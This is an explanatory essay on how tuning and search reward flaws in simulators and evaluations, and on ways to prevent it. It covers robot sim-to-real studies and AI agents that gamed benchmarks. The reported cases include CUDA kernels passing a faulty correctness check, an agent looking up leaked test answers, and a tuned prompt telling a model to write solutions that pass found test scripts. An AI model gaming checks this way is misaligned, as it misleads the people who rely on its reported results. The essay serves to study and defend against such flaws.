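The whole improvement came from one setting, which controls whether an agent that hits a wall slides along it or stops. The challenge settings allow sliding. Habitat then measures the straight line between the start and end of the slide, even if that line passes through the wall, so a policy can appear to take a route shorter than the shortest possible one. The physical robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact, and policies that relied on sliding failed badly on it.

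These correlations are rough because each comes from only nine policies. By the usual formula, the 95% range is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Kadian and colleagues also picked the best of 22 settings by testing them on the same nine policies, which is a small case of selection on noise. Nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time on the old settings, which left little variation to correlate. The finding is still convincing, mainly because the researchers could see how the exploit worked and the real robot couldn't do it.

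They conclude that the challenge might have had different winners on a real robot. They didn't run the actual entries, so the ranking is doubtful but not shown to be wrong. The high scores are more clearly in doubt, because turning off sliding lowered the path-weighted score of every policy on a larger set of scanned buildings, in one case from 0.66 to 0.35.

The published scores also allow a rough check on selection. The policy with the highest path-weighted score in the simulated room, 0.81, was also the best on the robot, with 0.74. Its flaw term of 0.07 was slightly below the average of 0.10 for all nine policies, so picking the top scorer did not favour the exploit. But the next two policies, both trained with sliding on, scored 0.80 in simulation and only 0.58 and 0.61 on the robot. A lead of 0.01 after 45 runs is mostly luck, and with slightly different luck the winner would have had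 a flaw term of about 0.2.

### A design that depended on sliding

Some researchers learned from this. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned sliding off so that agents could not exploit it, and most later navigation code does the same, although sliding remained on by default.

Five years later, the switch turned out to have distorted a comparison between network architectures. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) studied a task in which the agent sees a photograph and has to find the place it shows. The best agents used a large network that had first learned to compare images. A much smaller network, trained by reinforcement learning alone, had reached a 92% success rate, close to the large network's 94%. This suggested that learning to compare images first might be unnecessary,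 but the small network's code had sliding switched on.

Monaci and colleagues trained both designs and some variants under identical conditions, once with sliding and once without.

| Design | Success with sliding | Success without sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Large network with prior training | 90.5% | 81.7% |
| Published small network | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| The same without its image-reshaping step | 83.2% | 44.6% |
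| Vision transformer without prior training | 71.1% | 35.3% |

The large network leads in both columns, but its lead over the published small network grows from 7 points to 50. Among the three designs without prior training, the published one scores highest with sliding and lowest without it, so a researcher who chose among them by score with sliding on would have picked the one that did worst in the more realistic setting. This is a fairly direct example of a simulator flaw favouring a design, although nobody has shown that the original developers arrived at theirs this way.

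Clean data splits did not prevent the mistake. All these scores come from buildings the agents had never seen, and the researchers used a third set of buildings to decide which training checkpoint to keep. Watching the agents might not have helped much either, since an agent gliding past a wall doesn't look strange.

Cheating explains only part of the small network's drop. When Monaci and colleagues took the policy trained with sliding and switched sliding off, it still succeeded 54.6% of the time, 29 points less than before but well above the 31.7% of the policy trained without sliding. With some further training, the policy that had learned with sliding reached 65.7%. Agents that can't slide get stuck so often that they rarely see the goal, and the researchers think this leaves them undertrained. Allowing sliding therefore helped with training, even though it made evaluation misleading.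 All of these tests were in simulation, so they don't show how any of the designs would perform on a robot.

### Newer comparisons of simulators and robots

Recent studies of robot arms report much better agreement between simulated and real results than Habitat's original settings gave. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real trials and found a correlation of 0.96. The results for opening and closing things also agreed, but with fewer real trials and wider margins of error. *DREAM* (2026) tested three policy architectures on two tasks, both on a real robot and in a simulated reconstruction of its workspace. Success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower in the simulator, but comparing the policies gave the same result in both.

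*X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on general tasks, which fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. On one task, placing glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. On another, it did well in both but in different ways, which success rates don't show. These correlations describe one policy across many tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether the policy that does best in simulation would also do best in reality.

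A high correlation describes only the policies that researchers tested, so it offers limited reassurance about tuning. The policy in *X2Real* had trained on no simulated data, and the four kinds of policy in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which also reports strong correlations, had learned from real-world data. These policies had no opportunity to learn a simulator's flaws, whereas the Habitat policies had trained in the simulator for 500 million steps. Small studies can also miss rare exploits. If one design in a hundred leads to an exploit, a study of nine policies has only a 9% chance of including such a design.

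Even without exploits, simulated and real scores agree less closely among policies that are nearly equal, and most choices late in a project are between such policies. For example, if the correlation is 0.96 across a wide range of policies, it would be about 0.65 within a group whose simulated scores vary only a quarter as much, assuming the simulator's errors stay the same size.

This matters because people want to use these simulators to choose policies. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) recommends its simulator for selecting which checkpoints, the saved stages of a training run, to try on the robot. In one test, packing a toy, success peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality, so selecting by simulated success would have picked the right checkpoint. However,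 each checkpoint had only 16 to 27 trials, and choosing among a few stages of one run gives little chance to select for a policy that exploits the simulator's flaws. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) is more cautious about longer searches, and warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a robot by raising its simulated score.

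## Design search for language models and by AI agents

In most of the robotics studies, a person ran the outer loop or a tuning program adjusted a fixed list of settings. An AI agent built on a language model can now run the loop by writing a design as code, running it, reading the score and writing the next version. It can try hundreds of designs without anyone looking at most of them, and its code can affect how the score is computed. The US standards agency NIST considers loopholes an especially serious problem in tests of agents, which can often run code or use the internet.

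### Choosing by validation score

MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) used 22 of them to study how agents search for solutions. Each agent writes a script that trains a model and reports its average validation score over five splits of the training data. For 24 hours the agent repairs, improves or combines earlier scripts, then submits the one with the highest score. The best agent earned a Kaggle medal in 47.7% of attempts.

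The researchers then made the final choice by test score instead, which no real competitor could do. The medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. Using test scores throughout the search raised the rate by 9.4 and 12.4 points for two agents that explored widely, and by 15 and 16.6 points for two that always built on the current best script. For the agents that explored widely, changing only the final choice produced the whole gain.

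These figures overstate the harm from selection on noise, because choosing by test score favours scripts that were lucky on the test set. Someone who chose by each script's true quality would have gained less than someone who chose by test score. The scores over time are better evidence. When the researchers reran AIDE, an earlier agent, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising over the 24 hours, while the rate on test data levelled off and even fell slightly.

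Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *AIRA2*, using a newer agent on 30 competitions. In one version, the agent's scripts again reported their own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every script on the same hidden tenth of the labelled data, and the final choice was based on another hidden tenth. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the agent would have beaten.

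| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts report their own scores | 43.4% | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Separate program, fixed hidden data | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The differences at 24 and 72 hours are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Most of the advantage had appeared after three hours, so gradual overfitting during a long search can't be the main explanation. The agent also did almost as well when the final choice was based on the same data that guided the search. This suggests that three days of adaptive search caused little overfitting to those data, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting could become a problem with more computing power.

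They attribute the earlier decline to "evaluation noise", but they use the term for both lucky data splits, which lead to selection on noise, and bugs in the scoring code, which lead to selection on flaws. Their example of a bug comes from a competition to predict votes on Chatbot Arena. One script stored the correct answers in a form that its scoring function didn't recognise, so the function returned an error of zero whatever the model predicted. No correctly scored script could beat that, and a new split of the data would have given zero again.

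Even a rare bug can ruin a long search. On slow tasks, one worker can evaluate about 1 to 20 scripts a day, so the eight workers in this system could evaluate 24 to 480 in three days. If 1% of scripts had such a bug, the chance of evaluating at least one of them would be between 21% and 99%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 15 to 20 points came from bugs and how much from luck, because the new scoring method removed both.

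### An agent's own notes

In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, an AI agent ran a search that raised a simulated cheetah's score from 3,512 to 7,622. Each experiment trained a policy for ten minutes and averaged its return over ten episodes. The researchers don't appear to have retrained the winning design on fresh seeds, so it's unclear how much of the 7,622 was luck.

The paper does report an average for the cheetah task over three independent searches, 5,267 ± 480, up from a baseline of 1,537. The difference between this average and the logged search's 7,622 shouldn't be attributed to luck, because the logged search started from a very different score. Nor can the logged search be one of the three, because including a score of 7,622 among three that average 5,267 would make their spread at least twice the reported 480 by any usual measure.

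Luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise of 4,110 points. If the roughly 80 designs were equally good, the standard deviation between training runs would have to be about 1,700 points for the best of them to gain that much on average. But a standard deviation of about 500 would be enough for luck to account for most of the last improvement, which increased exploration and added 1,380 points. In its notes on an Atari game, the agent warns that the same settings can give very different results.

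The same system also tuned written instructions for other language models, and in that work the researchers did test on fresh data. One task was to improve the instructions for GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 jobs done by typing commands into a computer. The agent worked with 22 training jobs and 22 validation jobs, and the researchers kept the other 45 for the final test.

| Instructions | Validation jobs | Test jobs |
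|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 35.6% |
| Tuned | 71.2% | 53.3% |

The original instructions did about equally well on the validation and test jobs, so the test jobs were probably not much harder. But the gain was 36 points on the validation jobs and only 18 on the test jobs. Selection on noise probably explains much of this difference, since 22 jobs is a small sample and three evaluations of the best instructions gave 77%, 77% and 59%. The comparison is rough because the validation figures come from one search and the test figures are averages over three searches.

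The change that helped most was telling the model to find a task's test scripts and write its solution to pass them. This can also help on new Terminal-Bench tasks, so testing on those tasks wouldn't reveal that the instruction would be useless in work that has no test scripts.

Agents can guard against lucky scores without being told to. On a question-answering task, an agent re-evaluated its best instructions, got a score 4.2 points lower, and decided to trust only consistent gains of 3 to 5 points. Restricting the agent's feedback may also help. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 52% when the agent saw only the average validation result and about 50% when it could see results for individual problems. The theory of limited feedback predicts this difference, but the evidence is weak because the test had only 30 problems.

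### Rewards written for a real robot

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model design on hardware. A language model wrote reward functions for making a four-legged robot run forward. The system trained policies with these rewards in simulation and used the results to improve the rewards. The researchers compared rewards written with and without instructions to keep the robot's behaviour safe. Without those instructions, the search produced a policy that ran fast in simulation but did badly on the real robot.

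This looks like selection on flaws, because the search favoured simulated speed and the resulting gait didn't work in the target. But training could have produced the same gait under most of the rewards written without safety instructions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of training. It does show that a few sentences in the instructions can affect whether a design works outside the simulator.

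### Fast programs that passed a faulty check

The clearest case of agents benefiting from a flawed evaluation comes from Sakana AI, a Japanese company that used language models to write faster kernels, which are programs that do basic calculations such as matrix multiplication on graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a search over 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark.

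1. A language model translates standard code into a kernel.
2. A checker compares the kernel's output with that of the standard code. If they differ, the model tries again.
3. Several language models propose new versions, four at a time. They can see up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest.
4. The system stores successful kernels in an archive and uses them as examples for new tasks.

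Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer produced kernels at least as fast as the standard code on 186 tasks, where the median speed-up was 1.52 times. A few kernels were at least 50 times faster. Within days, outsiders had failed to reproduce the claimed gains, and Sakana AI admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. The exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to the company's statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

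Sakana AI's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes similar behaviour. Some models called existing library code instead of writing their own, some wrote a kernel but never used it, and some produced kernels that did no work but still seemed to return the right answer.

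A typical real gain is about 1.5 times, so almost any fake gain of 50 times will win. The public archive from the original search holds about 30,000 kernels, or about 120 per task. If each had an independent 1% chance of being a fake that passed the check, a fake would win on about 70% of tasks. The true rate is unknown, and kernels for the same task are far from independent because the models see earlier winners. A fake that passes the check can become an example for the next round, and it could also spread to other tasks through the archive.

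This is selection on flaws, because the language models proposed the kernels and the search kept the fastest ones that passed. Training can't have caused it, since the search didn't change the models' parameters. Running the same faulty check on new inputs would not have caught a kernel that avoids the check. A large speed-up doesn't prove that a kernel exploits a flaw. One of the tasks with a very large speed-up was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, where standard code can waste most of its time multiplying by zeros.

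Later researchers have had to clean up the archive before using it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took 59 tasks and reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each. The researchers rejected any kernel classed as gaming the test or merely calling standard code, and moved on to the next fastest. Someone could measure selection directly by also applying this review to randomly drawn kernels for comparison.

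### Record results that failed an audit

Hiding the validation answers doesn't help if an agent can find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their agent on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine learning research, where it beat the best recorded result on 11 tasks. They then read the code behind those 11 wins and found problems in five.

On a task about financial questions, the agent found a public copy of the dataset that included the test answers and looked them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best recorded result. On a language task, it trained on data that included the test set. On a programming task, it chose a model that had probably been trained on the benchmark's problems. In the other two cases, which are milder, the agent used models that other people had already trained on a very similar task, which gives an advantage but isn't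 a leak.

These results would probably hold in a rerun with new seeds, because all three of the agent's record-beating runs on the language task used the leaked data, and every run on the programming task used the suspect model. The agent seems to have taken these shortcuts readily, which also makes it less likely that a long search was needed to find a rare cheat.

The audit found similar problems in at least two of the nine tasks where the agent set no record. The share was higher among the records, at five of 11, but with so few tasks the difference is almost no evidence about selection. The type of task seems to matter more. Five of the six clean records were in chemistry or forecasting, where the agent trained its models from scratch, while all five flagged records involved language or code.

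### Search compared with training

An agent that finds loopholes by searching may find more if it also learns from its successes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared search alone with search plus learning, using simulations of 32 real regulations as they stood before legislators closed known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies, and a second model simulated their consequences and scored them. The researchers did not tell the first model to look for loopholes.

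The researchers gave four methods the same number of attempts. Only reinforcement learning changed the model's parameters.

| Method | Known loopholes found |
|---|---|
| Many independent attempts | 53.8% |
| Repeated attempts, with each loophole closed once found | 42.8% |
| Evolutionary search over strategies | 53.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% |

Search alone found most of what reinforcement learning found. Reinforcement learning's 7.5-point lead over the best search method came from training. Repeated attempts did worse than independent ones, so using earlier results doesn't always help a search find more exploits.

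The loopholes were in the rules rather than the simulator, as with a badly written reward. Liu and colleagues checked this by asking the trained model which of two plans the simulator would score higher. The model couldn't reliably predict the answer, which suggests it hadn't simply learned which plans the simulator scores highly. Liu and colleagues also count every loophole a method finds, whether or not a designer would have chosen that strategy. Their results therefore measure how easily search and training discover exploits, not how often an outer loop would select one.

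### Tuning against behavioural tests

Developers also tune language models against behavioural tests, such as those that check whether a model deceives people or misuses its access to a computer. They train a model, run the test, adjust the training data and try again. The test scenarios stand in for real use, much as a simulator stands in for a robot's surroundings.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments of this kind on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Some less direct training carried over much better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

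The failure of direct training to carry over is a training effect, because it concerns what a model learns from one set of data. It becomes an outer-loop effect when a developer tries several kinds of training data and keeps the one with the best test score. The developer could then select data that resembles the test, even if training on it does not improve behaviour elsewhere.

Choosing the version with the best score adds a separate error, because the score depends partly on luck. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions of a model on 200 scenarios, and every version has a true misbehaviour rate of 5% in such scenarios. The lowest measured rate will average about 2.4%, but that version would average about 5% on 200 new scenarios of the same kind. The same error arises when a company tests many private versions on Chatbot Arena and publishes the best score. Checking many behaviours at once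 gives the developer more feedback to overfit to, as it does on leaderboards with several criteria.

But if one version has learned to behave well only in scenarios written in the test's style, its rate could be close to zero on both sets. Writing another 200 scenarios in that style wouldn't reveal the problem. A separate audit might, if its scenarios differ from the test's in the ways that matter and the developer hasn't also used the audit to choose the model.

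## Ways to keep tuning from rewarding simulator flaws

Researchers can remove nearly all the luck from a winning configuration's score with little extra effort, by testing it on fresh seeds and keeping good records. Preventing a search from favouring simulator flaws is harder because it requires information from outside the simulator, such as results from other environments, a different physics engine or trials on a robot.

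### Rerunning the winner

Suppose a researcher compares 100 equally good designs, and each measured success rate has a standard error of 2 points. The best score will be about 5 points too high on average, because the largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the centre on average. To remove this bias, she can run the winner again on the same number of new episodes, which adds 1% to the total number of episodes. The new score will be right on average, with a standard error of 2 points.

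When a researcher reruns a design, the new score has to replace the old one, because averaging the two would leave half the bias. If she reruns the best five designs and publishes the highest new score, selection will bias that score too. It would be about 2.3 points too high if the five designs were equally good. She can avoid this by using one rerun to choose a design and another to report its score.

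*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a similar split, with fewer than 30 runs per setting to choose a winner and then perhaps 100 to evaluate it. The larger number of runs is practical because only the winning setting needs them.

Eimer and colleagues recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing. Researchers should make this split before the search starts. They can also split the environment's variations, the starting states, the network's initial parameters and the tuning program's random choices. On Bigfish, a video game, the settings chosen by one population-based tuning program did about five times worse on test seeds than on tuning seeds.

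Comparing two methods also requires knowing how much each one was tuned. If two methods are equally good but one's developers try 100 designs and the other's try 10, the first will look about 1.9 points better on average, again assuming a standard error of 2 points. Rerunning both winning designs removes that advantage. But when designs differ in quality, the longer search also tends to find a better one, so Eimer and colleagues recommend giving competing methods the same search budget. They also ask researchers to report the search space, tuning method and seeds, and to retune a baseline if nobody knows how its settings were chosen. An automatic log that starts with the first training run is probably the best way to get an accurate count of the designs tried (k), because people forget the ones they abandoned early.

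### Environments the designer hasn't seen

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) points out that a designer with a simulator can learn almost everything about a test in advance. The designer could even submit an agent that already contains the best policy for a standard task, and it would beat every agent that has to learn. The paper proposes testing agents on many environments drawn from a distribution. In one competition, for example, a simulated helicopter had to hover in wind that changed from trial to trial, so designers couldn't build in the right correction beforehand.

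Designers who know the distribution of environments can draw as many practice environments as they like. This works well when the distribution matches the target, but the distribution is often only a guess, and designers can then tune their agents to its mistakes. Whiteson and colleagues therefore also describe a secret version, in which designers get a fixed set of practice environments and someone else tests their agents on new ones from the same hidden distribution.

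One study tested the use of separate tuning and test environments on variations of three small tasks that distorted and rescaled the agent's observations. It tried 3,024 configurations of each of three kinds of agent, with one trial per configuration in each of 25 tuning environments, and then ran the best configuration of each kind in 100 new environments. On all three tasks, an agent that adapted to the range of its observations did significantly better than one with a fixed range, and about as well as one given the correct ranges in advance. With only a single environment, a designer could have looked up the range, so adapting would have brought no benefit.

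The researchers admit they chose variations that favour the adaptive agent. The experiment shows that held-out environments can reward a different kind of design, but it doesn't test whether keeping those environments secret helps, because the researchers ran the tests themselves.

Keeping the test distribution secret requires a trusted third party. Whiteson and colleagues consider this feasible for a competition, where everyone takes the test at about the same time, but probably infeasible for comparing agents over many years. They also suggest drawing a new distribution at random for each round of testing, which removes the need for secrecy but could take too many trials to be practical.

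Hidden environments lose their value if designers keep submitting agents and using the scores to revise them. Thresholdout or the Ladder could slow this, though both work poorly with only a few dozen environments. Hidden environments also can't expose a flaw they all share, such as a mistake in the helicopter's rotor physics.

### Randomising what a policy shouldn't rely on

Randomisation during training can discourage an exploit before a policy comes to depend on it. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, divides a simulation into two parts. The "base set" contains the interactions that the robot needs for its task, such as how its wheels respond to motor signals. Everything else is there only because the program can't run without some value for it. Jakobi changes these features at random from trial to trial, so a controller that relies on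 them becomes unreliable and scores badly. He also varies the base set enough to cover the model's errors.

For the walker, the researcher should randomise the difference between the two feet. Suppose skidding earns 3,500 points when the right foot is slippery and 1,500 when it isn't, while ordinary walking always earns 3,000. Skidding wins in the faulty simulator, but if the foot is slippery in only half the episodes, skidding averages 2,500 and loses. If skidding earned 6,000 points with the slippery foot and still 1,500 without it, it would average 3,750 and win. To guard against such large exploits, the researcher should select on scores from the worst episodes instead of the average score. Jakobi's method has a similar rule, which gives the maximum score only to controllers that perform reliably.

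The method can produce working robots from very crude simulations. Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), evolved controllers for an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. He didn't model legs colliding or the belly dragging on the ground, because neither happens when the robot walks properly. In his simulation, even a raised leg pushes the robot along a little, though more weakly the higher it is. This is physically wrong, but the fastest way to move under this rule is to lift the legs that are swinging the wrong way, which is also how to walk. A controller that exploits the error still learns the right behaviour. Jakobi reports that the controllers transferred perfectly to the real robot.

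This saves a lot of modelling work. For *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had earlier built detailed mathematical models of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, using measured parameters. But a minimal simulation depends more on the designer's judgement. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) object that Jakobi gives no general method for deciding what to randomise and how, and that this is especially hard for walking robots. The eight-legged robot shows that it can be done, and Jakobi did publish a seven-step guide, but it leaves the difficult choices to the designer. He also warns in the guide that no good controller may evolve if there is too much variation.

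Domain randomisation applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, usually by varying properties such as friction and mass. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on three simulated robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020). They selected hyperparameters on one set of altered robots and tested on eight others, in which some body parts had the highest friction in the range and the rest had the lowest. The table gives average returns on those eight tests over ten training seeds.

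| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 |

The cheetah did worse because its policy specialised in low friction and lost performance at other levels, although it had trained on the whole range of 0.1 to 0.9 times normal friction. When Vinitsky and colleagues trained and tested with a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation gave the most robust policy. The range is therefore another setting to tune, and a researcher who tries several ranges and keeps the best is using the outer loop again.

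All these tests ran in MuJoCo, so they provide no evidence about physical robots. Randomisation also can't cover an effect that nobody put into the simulator, like the worn gear that Muratore and colleagues suspected in their cart.

### A second simulator

A policy that exploits how one simulator calculates contact should do badly in a simulator that calculates it differently. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2016) describes using two simulators with different weaknesses to evolve a ball kick for the Nao, a humanoid robot. The kick transferred to the real robot "with reasonable fidelity". This is encouraging, but one successful kick is little evidence of what share of exploits a second simulator catches.

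A good check can still fail in a long search. Suppose ten of 200 designs produce exploits that outscore every legitimate policy, and the second simulator has an 80% chance of exposing each exploit. The researcher tests the policies from the highest score down and chooses the first one that passes. If the ten exploits use unrelated flaws, there is an 89% chance that at least one passes and she chooses an exploit. If they all use the same flaw, they pass or fail together, and the chance is 20%.

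The main extra work in using a second simulator is building another model of the robot and keeping its masses and motors consistent with the first. The second simulator will also have flaws, so some gaits that would work on the real robot will fail in it. If a researcher tests every design in both simulators and selects on the combined score, she will tend to select designs that exploit flaws the two share. The second simulator is more informative if she uses it only to test a few finalists.

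### Physical trials during the search

Sylvain Koos and colleagues developed the transferability approach, which uses a few trials on a robot to learn where the simulator is accurate. Mouret and colleagues explain it with a four-legged robot whose gait depends on only two numbers. A gait's score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. They first ran an ordinary evolutionary search ten times in simulation and tried each winning gait on the robot. The winning gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the robot.

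The gaits differed in only two numbers, so the researchers could map the whole range, using 5,500 trials in simulation and another 5,500 on the robot. The simulator had four regions of high scores, while the robot seemed to have only one. Gaits in one of the simulator's best regions did very badly on the robot, but many others covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot.

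This is unusually direct evidence that choosing by simulated score can favour a simulator's errors. The two numbers determine the gait completely, so no inner loop could have produced the exploit. It is less clear how much of the 883-millimetre difference comes from selection. Anyone with both maps could find out by comparing the average difference over all gaits with the winners' difference.

The transferability approach changes the search as follows.

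1. Each gait gets two scores, its distance in simulation and a prediction of how closely the robot's movement would match the simulated movement.
2. The prediction comes from gaits that the robot has already tried, with more weight on those that behave similarly in simulation. The method compares distance, average body height and final direction.
3. Every 20 generations, the robot tries the gait that differs most from the rest of the population, and the result improves the predictions.
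4. At the end, the researchers take the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted match is good enough.

With 40 gaits per generation, 200 generations and about ten physical trials, this method found gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and on the robot. They did significantly better on the robot than gaits from every alternative the researchers tested, including searching directly on the robot with 20 trials and adjusting the best gait from simulation on the robot afterwards. The chosen gaits still fell short of the best available, which covered about 1,500 millimetres.

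Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting whether a gait will transfer is easier than predicting how far the robot will walk. A simple rule, such as a limit on how fast the legs swing, may be enough to recognise a gait that the simulator can't model. Predicting the distance would mean relearning much of the physics from a handful of trials.

The approach needs a robot that can survive bad gaits, and someone has to choose which features to compare and how closely they must match. A controller with only two parameters is also an easy test. Ten trials would cover far less of the behaviour that a neural network can produce, and the prediction could be badly wrong for a gait unlike any the robot has tried. A search for high predicted agreement may well find those errors, just as it finds errors in the simulator's physics.

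### Warnings, limits and videos

A simulator's own warnings are the easiest way to detect an exploit. A tuning program could record warnings like the one the cartwheeling cheetah triggered. It could also compare speed and energy with what the planned machine can deliver. A 20-kilogram robot whose motors supply 500 watts can't climb faster than about 2.5 metres a second, so a policy that sustains a faster climb is getting energy that the motors didn't supply. Mouret and colleagues mention simulated robots that bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A limit on the body's height would catch this.

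A sudden jump in score is another reason to watch the video, though real improvements can also be abrupt. Neither check is likely to catch a small exploit that looks normal, like the sliding in Habitat.

If a detector rejects designs, it becomes part of the selection criterion, and tuning can favour exploits that it misses. Suppose a program discards any simulated cheetah that moves faster than 12 metres a second. One that cartwheels at 11.9 metres a second passes and beats one that runs at 10. Rejecting every gait that looks strange has the same effect, because exploits that look normal still pass.

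It makes sense to keep one or two checks out of the search and apply them only to the finalists. If the finalists fail those checks more often than randomly chosen designs do, the search has probably favoured exploits that pass the other checks. Once the researcher tunes in response to the results, the reserved checks become part of the search too.

### A plan for 200 designs and 30 physical trials

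Suppose the researcher can train 200 designs in simulator A. She also has simulator B, which uses different physics code, and time for 30 trials on a real walking robot. She measures the share of trials in which the robot crosses a ten-metre course without falling. The plan below is one reasonable way to use these resources, and the exact numbers aren't critical.

1. Before training, she sets aside test seeds, decides on speed and energy limits, and reserves one further check, such as how much the feet slip. She randomises the friction of each foot and starts a log of every run. There is nothing to compare yet, but she can't add these safeguards later without being influenced by the results.

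2. She draws 40 designs at random and trains them all before looking at any scores. She can compare them with each other in A, allowing for noise, and they give her a baseline that tuning hasn't influenced.

3. She chooses the other 160 designs in the light of earlier results. After every 16, she tries one gait on the robot, picking one unlike those it has already tried, and steers away from gaits that A models badly. This uses ten physical trials. A's scores are still a rough guide to which designs do better in A, but the top score is no longer a fair estimate. With a standard error of 2 points and 200 equally good designs, it would be about 5.5 points too high. The ten physical trials have shaped the search, so she can't use them to estimate how well the final policy will work.

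4. She reruns the top ten policies in A on the test seeds. Each new score is a fair estimate of that policy's success in A, although the highest of the ten is again likely to be a little too high.

5. She runs those ten in B for the first time. For comparison, she also runs ten policies drawn at random from the first 40 in both simulators, leaving out any that hardly ever succeed, because they have little to lose. If the tuned policies lose more between A and B than the random ones, tuning has probably favoured flaws that A has and B lacks. The test is weak, because if the losses have a standard deviation of 15 points, only a difference of about 14 points or more would stand out. She can make this comparison only once, before B's scores influence her choices.

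6. She applies the reserved check, watches the videos and picks one policy that does well in both simulators. Its scores in A and B have now both helped to select it, so neither is a fair estimate of its success. New seeds would correct for luck, but not for a flaw that A and B share.

7. She gives the chosen policy the remaining 20 physical trials, with starting positions that she didn't use in the first ten. Their success rate is a fair estimate for the conditions she tests. If the robot succeeds 16 times, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% range of about 58% to 92%. She can't conclude that this policy is better on the robot than the other finalists, because they had no such trials.

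If the researcher goes back to tuning after seeing disappointing results, the last 20 trials become feedback like the first ten, and she will need new trials to evaluate the next policy.
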